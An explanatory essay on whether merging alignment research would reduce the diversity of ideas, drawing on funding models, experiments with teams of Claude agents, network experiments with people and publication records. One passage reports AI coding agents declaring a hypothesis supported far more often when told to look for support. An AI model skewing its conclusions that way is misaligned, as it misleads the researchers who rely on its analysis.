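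They make an exception to their view on communication when teams are isolated temporarily to check each other's results. The Event Horizon Telescope project had four teams produce images of a black hole separately, each with its own method, before comparing them. The similar results were more convincing because no team could have copied another's mistake. A merged alignment programme could test an important safety claim in the same way.

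One proposal is for funders to give most of their money to the most promising approaches and reserve smaller amounts for the others. The reserved share should be larger when accuracy matters more than speed. Funders could also coordinate, so that if one spends everything on a single topic, the others fund other topics. Coordination would give them some of a planner's power without merging them, as long as they still keep their rejections private.

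Wu and O'Connor point out that American businesses fund 72% of the country's research and development, so public funders can coordinate only part of it. They add that switching topics is easy in computer modelling but hard in fields that need special equipment or long training. They therefore suggest long-term grants for laboratories that stay with unpopular approaches, and extra compensation for their researchers, who are less likely to make a discovery that earns them credit. Where experts disagree about which approaches are promising, a weighted lottery could give every approach some chance of funding and the favourites a higher chance.

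Making companies share research might discourage them from paying for it. Wu and O'Connor suggest letting companies patent their results or keep them private for a fixed period. For safety research, a long delay could lead other developers to repeat a dangerous mistake that one company already knows about.

Diversity also makes it easier for interested parties to influence a field. Wu and O'Connor cite work by Holman and Bruner on how companies can do this without corrupting anyone, by funding only scientists whose methods tend to produce favorable results. A field with many methods gives a company more to choose from. A public planner could refuse such money, though it would face political pressure.

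A planner also has to know when an inferior method is worth keeping. Wu and O'Connor describe a new drug that works less well than the old one, so doctors stop studying it, though it would have been extremely effective combined with another therapy. A funder that compares approaches only by their results would make the same mistake.

A planner also can't assign people to a method that nobody has thought of. Kitcher's chemists started with two methods and only had to divide themselves between them. Wu and O'Connor expect people with different backgrounds and assumptions to think of more new methods. A central programme that divides its staff well among known approaches would still need to recruit people who don't all think like the planner, and give them time to work on ideas outside the plan.

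## What happens when the same AI systems do the research

The planner in Kitcher's models divides up people, but AI agents now do part of alignment research. These agents are language models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own, and many copies of one model may work on the same problem. If every group relies on the same few language models, the range of ideas could narrow even if no organisations merge. The result would be a monoculture, in which most researchers use the same methods, tools or assumptions and so have the same blind spots.

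### Nine copies of one model

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which the variety of ideas depended on how the AI agents started. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

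Each agent proposed its own ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code, so they formed something close to a complete network. Their main task was to train the strong model to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

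Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap, so it scores 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

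The agents that scored 0.97 each had a different starting direction, such as trying interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example had. The directions were deliberately vague, and the agents could change course based on their results. Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents that all had the same prompt. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the work, this team scored a little under 0.7, almost three times the human score.

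To measure the spread of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices at each point in time:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of agents working on a given family. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work on one family, 0.99 bits if five work on one and four on another, and 3.17 bits if each works on a different family. The team with a single prompt soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, while the team with different directions stayed spread out.

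Some of the gap between 0.97 and 0.7 could be luck, because there was only one team of each kind. The agents did worse when Wen and colleagues prescribed a sequence of steps. A research manager might conclude that it is better to tell agents where to start than how to work.

The best method also scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, and they tried only one. Still, the evidence that a wider search finds better methods comes from small models and a single kind of score.

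### One favourite method for each problem

In August 2026, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and power seeking. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents shared a survey of earlier research, a forum and a leaderboard. They proposed 1,601 ways of training small models to behave better.

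For each failure, the agents tended to settle on one kind of training. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues think the agents were following the dominant literature on each failure.

People who read the same literature can converge too. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training a model to stick to its own honest answers when a user pressures it.

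These percentages describe broad kinds of training, and methods of the same kind can differ in important ways. Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten narrower families. The average spread across these families stayed at about half its maximum and declined only slightly during a run. Most teams settled on one family partway through, but three kept exploring to the end.

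The agents didn't always stay with their first choice. On jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and on overconfident answers, they switched to another kind of training around halfway through, once that kind was doing better. In the bandit models, a community can't recover like this once everyone has dropped the better method.

It is unclear how much the narrowing hurt the results. The teams reached about 80% of their final scores in the first quarter of a run. Chen and colleagues read this as a sign that the exploratory phase was the productive one, but easy improvements usually come first, and the average spread of ideas hardly changed during the runs. Chen and colleagues also found no correlation between how widely agents explored and how well they did.

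### Keeping agents apart for longer

Different starting points seemed to help a lot in April but made no difference in August. Chen and colleagues ran 21 teams on jailbreaks. Seven teams started with no human idea, seven with one human idea shared by all five agents, and seven with a different human idea for each agent. The three kinds of team ended with similar scores.

Teams with five different ideas began with more variety (1.9 bits) than teams with one shared idea (1.5 bits). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is about the variety when ten of eleven consecutive methods belong to the same family. The instructions let agents abandon a human idea after giving it a fair try, and the leaderboard showed them what was working for everyone else.

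This experiment therefore tested only whether it helps to start with varied approaches, not whether it helps to maintain them. The April team kept working on different approaches and did better, but it used an older model on a different problem, and there was only one such team. If variety helps agents only while it lasts, a programme would have to keep them on different approaches for a fixed period, as it might with teams of people.

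Chen and colleagues also tried filtering ideas for novelty. In two extra runs, one on sycophancy and one on power seeking, agents could test a method only if another Claude model rated it as sufficiently surprising. With the filter, the best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34% of the possible improvement, and the best score on power seeking stayed at 41%. In separate simulated conversations, however, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, while the new method for sycophancy was worse. The filter led agents to try methods they wouldn't otherwise have tried, but one run on each problem is too few to show whether it usually helps.

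Isolating the agents from one another didn't help in the only test of it. A team working on sycophancy achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement without the forum and leaderboard, and 23.3% with them. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs of the same set-up differ by more than this, so the result is weak evidence against isolation.

Starting again with a new team may not bring many new ideas either. When researchers reran two automated alignment projects with new teams of Claude agents, the new teams used much the same strategies as the old ones and failed in the same ways. One rerun used a different Claude model, but its agents chose the same unusual piece of evidence as the first team, though nobody had suggested it to either team. Two institutes that give the same problem to the same family of models could likewise duplicate each other's work.

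### Whether AI systems really think alike

Using models from several companies might bring in more ideas, though perhaps fewer than the number of companies suggests. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on open-ended requests and found that models from different developers often gave very similar answers. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time reportedly described it as either a river or a weaver.

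In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated that test with 15 newer models and found a different pattern. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, but the rest contained dozens of other comparisons. They also objected that the software that measures similarity will rate any two answers to the same question as somewhat alike. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas still counted as convergent by the original study's standard. The original study's answers met that standard two to three times as often, so some of the similarity may be real. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison.

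Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. If a model can already produce unusual ideas, a research group can get more of them by changing the prompt, without waiting for a developer to train a different model.

In one study, AI agents analysed data in at least as many ways as people did. Seventy-three teams of researchers had already used identical data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each on the same task. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run and Codex about 18, while a sample of 20 human teams averaged 16.

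These agents worked alone, with no forum or leaderboard and no memory of earlier runs, which may be one reason they didn't converge. But they also had less room to converge, because the question and the data left only the details of the analysis open. Even then, 95% of Codex's runs used the same basic type of regression.

When Alizadeh and colleagues also told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, though the estimates hardly changed. In a merged programme that gives all its agents the same instructions, one badly worded sentence could bias every team's conclusions in the same direction.

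### Uniform advice and fitted advice

Many scientists will take advice from AI rather than hand over a whole project. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated this with the NK model, in which the value of each decision depends on other decisions. It compared communities with and without an AI adviser, running each set-up 1,000 times.

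In the main simulations, each of 100 scientists has an approach made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The AI can advise on ten of them, such as how to analyse data, but not on the other ten, such as how to work with patients. Each scientist has the expertise to change only some of the 20 alone. In every round, a scientist does one of three things:

1. With a 10% chance, the scientist looks at the most successful colleague in contact and copies that colleague's whole approach if it is better.
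2. Otherwise, the scientist may ask the AI and adopt its advice if that improves the approach. The frequency of asking varies between communities.
3. A scientist who does neither changes one decision independently and keeps the change if it helps.

Fazelpour and colleagues varied how far the problem could be split into separate parts. Each decision's contribution depends on its own setting and nine others. If all ten settings are in the same half of the problem, scientists can solve the two halves separately. If only six or seven are, a good choice in one half often depends on choices in the other.

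They tested three main kinds of AI advice:

| Kind of advice | What the AI recommends | When it improved the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The ten settings of the most successful scientist | When the problem was mostly separable and scientists asked in moderation |
| Randomised | The ten settings of a random scientist from the top tenth | For the same kinds of problem, but also with heavier use |
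| Personalised | The single change that would most improve the asker's own approach | Across most kinds of problem and rates of use, by varying amounts |

Uniform advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured variety as the number of decisions on which two scientists differed, added up over the whole run. When at least eight of the ten settings were in the same half, moderate use of uniform advice led to better final approaches despite the lower variety. When seven or fewer were, uniform advice helped little at best, and heavy use left the community worse off than having no AI.

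Uniform advice can do harm whether or not it works. If it works, everyone adopts the current leader's settings, and the community can get stuck at a local optimum. If it doesn't, scientists have used a round to ask for advice when they could have explored. Communities whose members could explore 15 of the 20 decisions themselves often gained early from the AI but finished behind similar communities without it, while those whose members could explore only five kept a small benefit.

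In alignment research, an AI that recommended the leading team's interpretability tool to everyone would waste the time of teams that hadn't trained their models to be readable. Randomising the advice, so that each team hears about a tool from a random successful team, would only replace one mismatched tool with another.

Personalised advice avoids this because it is based on what each team is already doing. At low rates of use, it preserved as much variety as using no AI, or slightly more. In a further test, the AI again recommended another scientist's ten settings, but chose the set that best suited the asker. This worked much better than uniform advice, so most of the advantage seems to come from how well the advice fits the asker. The gains were even larger when scientists focused their own exploration on the decisions the AI couldn't help with.

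The simulated adviser is better than any real one, because it sees each scientist's whole approach and knows exactly what every change would do. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse but produced the same pattern. The simulated scientists also recognise and reject bad advice immediately. Alignment researchers often can't, so bad advice could do them more harm than it does in the model.

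Today's AI assistants are probably between uniform and personalised. They can read a team's code and notes, but they may still prefer whatever is most common in the literature, as Claude did in August. Fazelpour and colleagues point out that personalised advice requires scientists to write down many things they normally leave unsaid. A single employer could require every team to do this, while a company might hesitate to give such detailed records to a rival's model.

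### AI and the spread of topics in science

Published research also provides evidence, though most of it concerns older kinds of AI. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, the papers that used AI, and it found about 311,000.

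To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space in which papers on similar subjects are close together. They drew samples of papers and measured how wide an area each sample covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that people worked on the same popular topics without engaging with each other's results.

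Scientists have good personal reasons to use AI, since those who used it published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with a lot of data, and that a topic's funding priority or earlier impact made almost no difference.

The study compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, so it doesn't show that a whole field becomes narrower when some of its members adopt AI. A field could cover more ground overall if AI users crowd into one part while everyone else continues as before. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish causation, and they call their results on recent generative AI preliminary. They also left out computer science, which includes most alignment research.

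AI can also draw people towards neglected topics. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins whose shape had been unknown rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins whose shape was already known. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been little, whereas many other AI tools need plenty of data before they are useful.

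In alignment research, having a good test for a problem is the equivalent of having abundant data. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public tests could already measure. If agents make quick, cheap progress on such problems, funders may neglect problems that nobody can score. Wen and colleagues hope instead that agents will take over the well-defined work and free people to pursue vaguer and riskier ideas. Funders could make that more likely by setting aside money for problems that nobody can score.

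### One project with many models, or many organisations with one

If ten organisations all ask the same model what to try next, their ideas may be little more varied than those of a single organisation. Each may also believe that it is exploring widely, because it can't see how similar the others' searches are to its own.

Running many copies of a model can partly make up for this. If a model proposes an unusual method only 2% of the time, a hundred independent proposals have an 87% chance of including it. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might compensate for poor judgement about which ideas are promising. But someone still has to persist with the unusual method if its first results are bad, and more copies won't help if the model never proposes the method.

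A single project could assign different directions to its agents and check whether the agents were still following them. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes a system that suggests directions suited to each researcher while reducing overlap across the group. A system like this has to know what everyone is working on. That is easier to arrange within one project than among competitors, though competitors could share a list of their topics.

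A single project could also deliberately use several models. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues for building communities of diverse AI models, partly because they can explore alternatives in parallel at little cost and without the friction that disagreement causes among people. But merging projects could just as easily reduce the number of models used. Anthropic's experiments used Claude agents, and if other companies also rely on their own models, keeping the companies separate preserves some variety by default. A national laboratory that chose one approved model for security or convenience would lose that variety.

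The choice of model affects how research is judged as well as which ideas are proposed. In the August experiment, Claude models surveyed the literature, proposed the methods, approved the code and conducted the final simulated conversations, though some of the main tests used fixed rules instead of an AI judge. If Claude has a blind spot about deception, the models could miss the same problem at every step. A programme that can afford only one model for its research agents could still use another company's model to check their work.

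The tests need variety too. Chen and colleagues had three teams of eight agents work on jailbreaks, with a different single test for each team. All three teams did well on their own tests, but the winning methods made almost no difference, on average, on three tests the agents hadn't seen. A national programme that relied on one shared test could therefore be misled, however many models and research directions it used.

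## What experiments with groups of people found

Simulated researchers copy one another by fixed rules, but real people may ignore a better answer or stay with their own idea out of pride. Experimenters have therefore tested the simulations' predictions about contact by randomly assigning people to groups and changing who could see whose work. Groups with less contact usually explored a wider range of ideas, and in several experiments they also found better answers. But in a two-week programming contest, the group that tried the fewest approaches found the best solution.

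### Hard searches with less contact

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers between 0 and 100 over 15 rounds. A hidden formula turned each guess into a score, and people saw the guesses and scores of their neighbours in a network. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results did well when scores rose to a single broad peak. When there were several peaks, groups with mostly local links and a few long ones did best. When the best score lay in a narrow range that was easy to miss, groups did better if people saw only their nearest neighbours.

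In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six a computer game about inventing remedies. Players could develop two separate lines of remedies, and the best remedies combined products of both. Fully connected groups copied their most successful members and soon lost most of their variety. Partly connected groups kept more variety and made complex remedies that no fully connected group made. The game rewards variety by design, because a group that drops one line can't make the best remedies.

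The timing of contact matters as well as the amount. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) had groups of three look for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw their partners' routes in every round, some in every third round and some never. Those in constant contact had good routes on average but found the best possible one less often than those working alone. Groups with intermittent contact did well on both measures, and their routes improved most when contact resumed after rounds apart. We would expect this result from Siggelkow and Levinthal's temporarily divided firm, though these were groups of three.

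### A competition among data scientists

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a task closer to research and people trained for it. They recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians for eight trials. Each trial compared two groups working on the same problem from the same starting points. Each group had ten people in seven of the trials and twenty in the other.

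The participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model, for example one that predicted a company's weekly sales. With 14 variables, there are 16,384 possible models. In each of 15 one-minute rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable or copy someone else's whole model. The scoring rewarded accuracy and penalised unnecessary variables.

In one group, everyone was connected to everyone else and saw a leaderboard of the four best models. In the other, people formed a ring and saw the models of their four nearest neighbours. Everyone therefore had about the same amount to read, but people in the complete network were all looking at much the same four models.

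The ring network found a better model than the complete network in all eight trials. If the type of network made no difference, the chance of the same type doing better in all eight would be 1 in 128. The ring's best model was 20% better on average, measured as progress from the group's starting average towards the best possible model. Four of the eight rings found the best possible model, and none of the complete networks did.

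The complete networks were ahead at first. After one round, their average score was 69% higher, because 64% of their members had copied the best model available. They improved little after that. People in the two kinds of group explored equally often, but good models spread more slowly around the rings, so people in the rings kept working from more varied models and found 36% more distinct solutions with the same amount of exploring. By the end, 84% of people in the rings had a better model than anyone in the matching complete network.

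Brackbill and Centola made their problems rugged by mixing each variable in real data with the next, so that some variables helped only in pairs. The resulting problems had between 9 and 16 local optima. Five of the eight trials, including all four in which a ring found the best model, used the same sales data with the columns shuffled, so the results are less varied than they would be from eight separate problems.

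The software also made people behave much like Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents. It offered the option to copy only when a neighbour had a better model, and it restored a person's old model whenever a change lowered their score, so nobody could accept a temporary loss to escape a local optimum. The experiment is strong evidence that skilled people get stuck under the conditions Lazer and Friedman simulated, but it can't show how often real research meets those conditions.

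### Why better-connected groups won in another experiment

*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Each person saw where a few others had drilled and how much they had found. Networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones, even though the map had features that should have favoured the slow ones.

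The studies may disagree partly because they defined a well-connected group differently. In Mason and Watts's experiment, each person saw the results of exactly three neighbours, and the eight networks differed only in how many steps information took to cross the group. Both findings could be true if a few links to distant members help a group but having everyone watch the same leaders hurts it.

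People's copying habits could also explain it. Mason and Watts attribute their result to individual decisions about when to explore and when to copy. Those decisions varied with the network and with how much higher the highest peak was than the others. In the data science competition, the network did not affect how often people explored.

Different copying rules could explain both results. In Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations, changing the copying rule reversed the ranking of networks, and slow networks did better when agents copied the best performer. The data scientists' software pushed them towards that rule by pointing them to better-scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by assigning people to both copying rules and both kinds of network in one experiment.

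### An open contest and a closed one

The experiment most like a research programme ran for two weeks and let people read and reuse one another's work in full. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a programming contest platform. Participants had to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School by writing a program to work out which gene segments had formed each of 100,000 genetic sequences. Each program's score combined accuracy and speed.

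Boudreau and Lakhani ranked the participants by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups. In the closed group, people could see one another's scores but not one another's code. In the open group, anyone could read every submission's code as soon as it arrived. The mixed group followed the closed group's rules for a week and then opened all its submissions, including those from the first week.

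| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

**Participation.** About 19% of people in the closed group submitted something, compared with 14% in the open group. On a simple test, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine, though Boudreau and Lakhani call it significant and say that adjusting for skill strengthens it. The difference in effort among those who took part is clearer. Participants in the closed group averaged about seven submissions each and reported working 14 hours, compared with three submissions and 10 hours in the open group.

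Fewer submissions don't necessarily mean less work, because a person who can read everyone's code has less need to test ideas by submitting them. In the open group, 30 of the 33 people who submitted anything looked at other people's solutions, 34 each on average.

The two groups also divided their prize money differently. Each had $1,000 a week, which in the closed group all went to the five best solutions. In the open group, half went to the five best and half to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used, so first prize fell from $500 to $250. Boudreau and Lakhani describe the even split as arbitrary, but because of it the experiment measures the combined effect of sharing and weaker rewards for winning. A programme that pays salaries instead of prizes might lose less effort than the open group did.

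**Variety.** Three experts recorded which of ten basic techniques each submission used, and counted each distinct combination as an approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, which must be partly because it made fewer submissions. It produced a new approach about once every 5 submissions, compared with once every 12 in the closed group, but this comparison favors the open group because new approaches become rarer as submissions accumulate.

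How heavily people favoured the popular approaches is a better sign of convergence. Boudreau and Lakhani squared each approach's share of submissions and added up the results, which gives a higher number when a few approaches dominate. The total was 0.149 in the open group and 0.099 in the closed one, equivalent to about 7 and 10 equally popular approaches. The number of submissions has little effect on these totals. Individuals in the open group also tried fewer approaches, an average of 1.67 each compared with 1.96 in the closed group.

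**Quality.** The open group's best program scored 100 and the closed group's scored 71, although the open group made less than a third as many submissions. Scores in the closed group rose and fell erratically as each person worked by trial and error, while most scores in the open group climbed together, close behind the leader's. The open group had a slightly lower median score than the closed group, so the benefit went to its top scorers.

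Less variety went with better performance because a contest like this involves both finding an approach and improving it. Code that several people have corrected and sped up can beat a larger number of separate first attempts. This works well if the approach they agree on can be improved a lot. If the early leader's approach had been a dead end, the same habits would have led the whole group to adopt it, and the closed group's 27 approaches would have been more useful.

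Boudreau and Lakhani found that every submission in the open group used an approach of above-average potential. This finding is partly circular as evidence that the group could recognise a promising approach. The researchers judged potential by the best score anyone achieved with an approach, and the open group's own improvements raised the scores of the approaches it favoured.

Of the three groups, the mixed group most resembles teams that are kept apart and then reunited. It tried almost as many approaches as the closed group and had the highest median score. Its best score fell between those of the other two groups, perhaps because people had only one week to build on one another's code. In this experiment, two weeks of sharing produced a better top solution than one week without sharing followed by one week with it.

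But there was only one group of each kind. One brilliant programmer who shared code early could have raised the whole open group's results, so its 33 members are not 33 independent tests of open sharing. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising the finding that the open group's work was of higher quality. They put more trust in the trade-off, in which early sharing reduces effort and narrows the search but makes it easier to build on others' work. They suggest early sharing for problems where people already know which approach is best, and sharing only finished work where wide experimentation is especially valuable.

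### Copying an answer and building on it

The data scientists who shared most did worse, while the programmers who shared most did better. One difference is that a programmer could read someone else's code, learn a trick from it and add the trick to a different program, whereas a data scientist could only take over a whole model and then change one variable at a time.

Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate?*, modelled a similar distinction. Each of their 16 simulated agents searches a rugged landscape with one of 100 skills, which lets it see some distant solutions that others can't. An agent can copy, which means jumping to its best neighbour's position, or collaborate, which means staying where it is and learning what its neighbours' skills would reveal from there.

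In the simulation, agents that only copied did better in a line, where each saw just its immediate neighbours, than in a complete network. When they copied in a complete network, their best solution was worse than the best found by agents working alone. Agents that only collaborated did better in the complete network, but many were left with worse solutions because good ones didn't spread. In highly connected networks, agents did better by collaborating first and copying later.

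Akçakır and colleagues offer this distinction as a way to reconcile Mason and Watts with the models that favour slow networks. It fits the programming contest better than the oil search, where people saw only where others had drilled and what they had found, and couldn't ask for advice. If the distinction holds for real researchers, full contact is less dangerous when teams use it to get help with their own approaches than when they use it to find out which approach is doing best.

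### When people have to agree

People searching for a good answer also have to agree on it, and sparse contact can prevent that. In *Coordination under local and noisy information*, Brocas and Carrillo (2025) ran a laboratory experiment in which people had a common goal but received unreliable information and shared it only locally. Groups agreed on the correct action less often when the network was larger, local links were fewer, and information was unevenly distributed. Small pockets of people kept the wrong belief.

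Undergraduates reached agreement more successfully than high school students because they tried more alternatives and were more willing to accept that they might be wrong. In Zollman's models, stubborn agents keep using a good method after an unlucky result, but in this experiment stubborn people held on to a mistake. This is compatible with the results in favour of less contact, because those come from searches for something new, while this experiment tested whether people could agree on what the existing evidence supported.

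A new method may also need support from several people before others will take it up. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* describes an earlier experiment by Damon Centola, in which health behaviours spread better through tightly knit clusters than through random links. In a cluster, several neighbours could recommend the same behaviour, which made people more likely to adopt it. Scattering the supporters of an unusual approach across a large organisation, one to a team, could therefore weaken it even if nobody tried to suppress it.

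*The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* finds benefits from putting a hub in the middle of a group when information flows both ways along each link, but not in networks with one-way links between a core and a periphery.

### What short tasks leave out

These experiments lasted from less than half an hour to two weeks, and every attempt received an exact score almost at once. With such scores, people can easily tell whether a colleague's solution is better and safely adopt it. The open group's success depended on a test that showed which program was better. When nobody can measure success until years later, people may instead copy whatever is fashionable or comes from a famous laboratory.

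The experimenters also chose problems that they could score, and in several cases they knew the best possible answer in advance. Participants never had to decide what counted as a solution, and they didn't have to persuade a funder that an unfamiliar idea was worth trying, because they could make any attempt the rules allowed.

Changing approach took the participants a minute or an evening. Most had no stake in their first idea, and none had to choose a career. A scientist who has spent ten years learning a method can't easily drop it after one bad result, so established researchers may hold on to different approaches for longer than the data scientists did. Students choosing a field are freer to join whichever approach is ahead, so the variety among today's researchers could still disappear as they retire, which would be too slow to show up in a two-week experiment.

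## What the publication and funding record of science shows

Publication and grant records cover scientists' whole careers, so they can reveal slow changes that a two-week experiment would miss. Researchers have used them to compare fields with and without a dominant scientist, grants with lenient and strict terms, and teams of different sizes. Each of these studies examines something that consolidation might bring, such as a powerful leader or less independent checking, but none examines a whole field merging into one project. Even the effects of larger teams and more bureaucracy on how fields develop are still unclear, according to *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*.

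It is also hard to tell cause from coincidence in most of these studies, because scientists choose their own teams and topics. Two studies led by the economist Pierre Azoulay come closer to an experiment.

### Fields that lost a star

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when its leading scientist dies. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, they used the search software of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to find other papers on the same subject. They treated each collection of papers as a small subfield, and compared the resulting 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive.

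After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, and everyone else published 8.6% more. Co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

The extra papers came mostly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but brought in newer ideas from elsewhere, and the growth was in papers that cited nothing from the subfield itself. Many of these papers turned out to be important, at least as measured by citations:

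| Long-run citations, compared with all biomedical papers of the same year | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| Second quarter | +1% (could be chance) |
| Third quarter | +3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The causal evidence is fairly strong. A star may retire or change topic because a field is running out of ideas, but a star's death is unlikely to be related to the state of the field, and about four in ten of these deaths were sudden. The two groups of subfields also followed similar paths until the death. The stars' presence therefore seems to have been keeping newcomers out.

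The stars don't seem to have kept outsiders away on purpose. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant proposals for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to deter outsiders. Outsiders' papers rose by about 18% in the subfields of stars with above-average grant funding but by only 1% in the others. They also tended to grow less where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, or where researchers in the subfield mostly worked with one another. These comparisons are less reliable than the main result, because tight-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways.

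A national project with a celebrated director and an official agenda could discourage outsiders in the same way, even if it rejected no proposals. But the study doesn't show that science as a whole became more varied after a star's death. The newcomers' total output stayed the same, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The gains were also largest in subfields that had been losing momentum before the death, so a leader may help a field at first and hold it back later.

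Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions, partly because gatekeeping might help a young field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions. They also advise against applying their results to fields like particle physics, where expensive equipment has already consolidated research into a few very large teams. There, they expect the rules for using the equipment to favour insiders when a leader dies.

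### Grants that tolerate failure

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, but thought the third, to develop a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail. The NIH awarded the grant and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it instead, knowing that failure would end the funding. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

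Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested whether more forgiving grants lead scientists to take more risks. In US biomedical research, they compared standard NIH grants with support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit organisation.

| | HHMI | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | A person, who can change direction | A project with planned results |
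| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Three to five years |
| Early failure | A lenient first review, and two more years of money for anyone HHMI drops | Renewal is unlikely after failure |
| What reviewers look at | The scientist's five best recent papers and a short plan | Preliminary results and a long list of achievements |

HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grantees. They also weighted the data to make the two groups as alike as possible.

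The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the prize winners, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, meaning papers with fewer citations than the least-cited paper they had written before joining HHMI.

The increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems, because total output rose by about as much and the share of papers that flopped hardly changed. Changes in what the HHMI scientists studied are better evidence. Their papers' keywords were newer than the comparison group's and changed more after they joined HHMI, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

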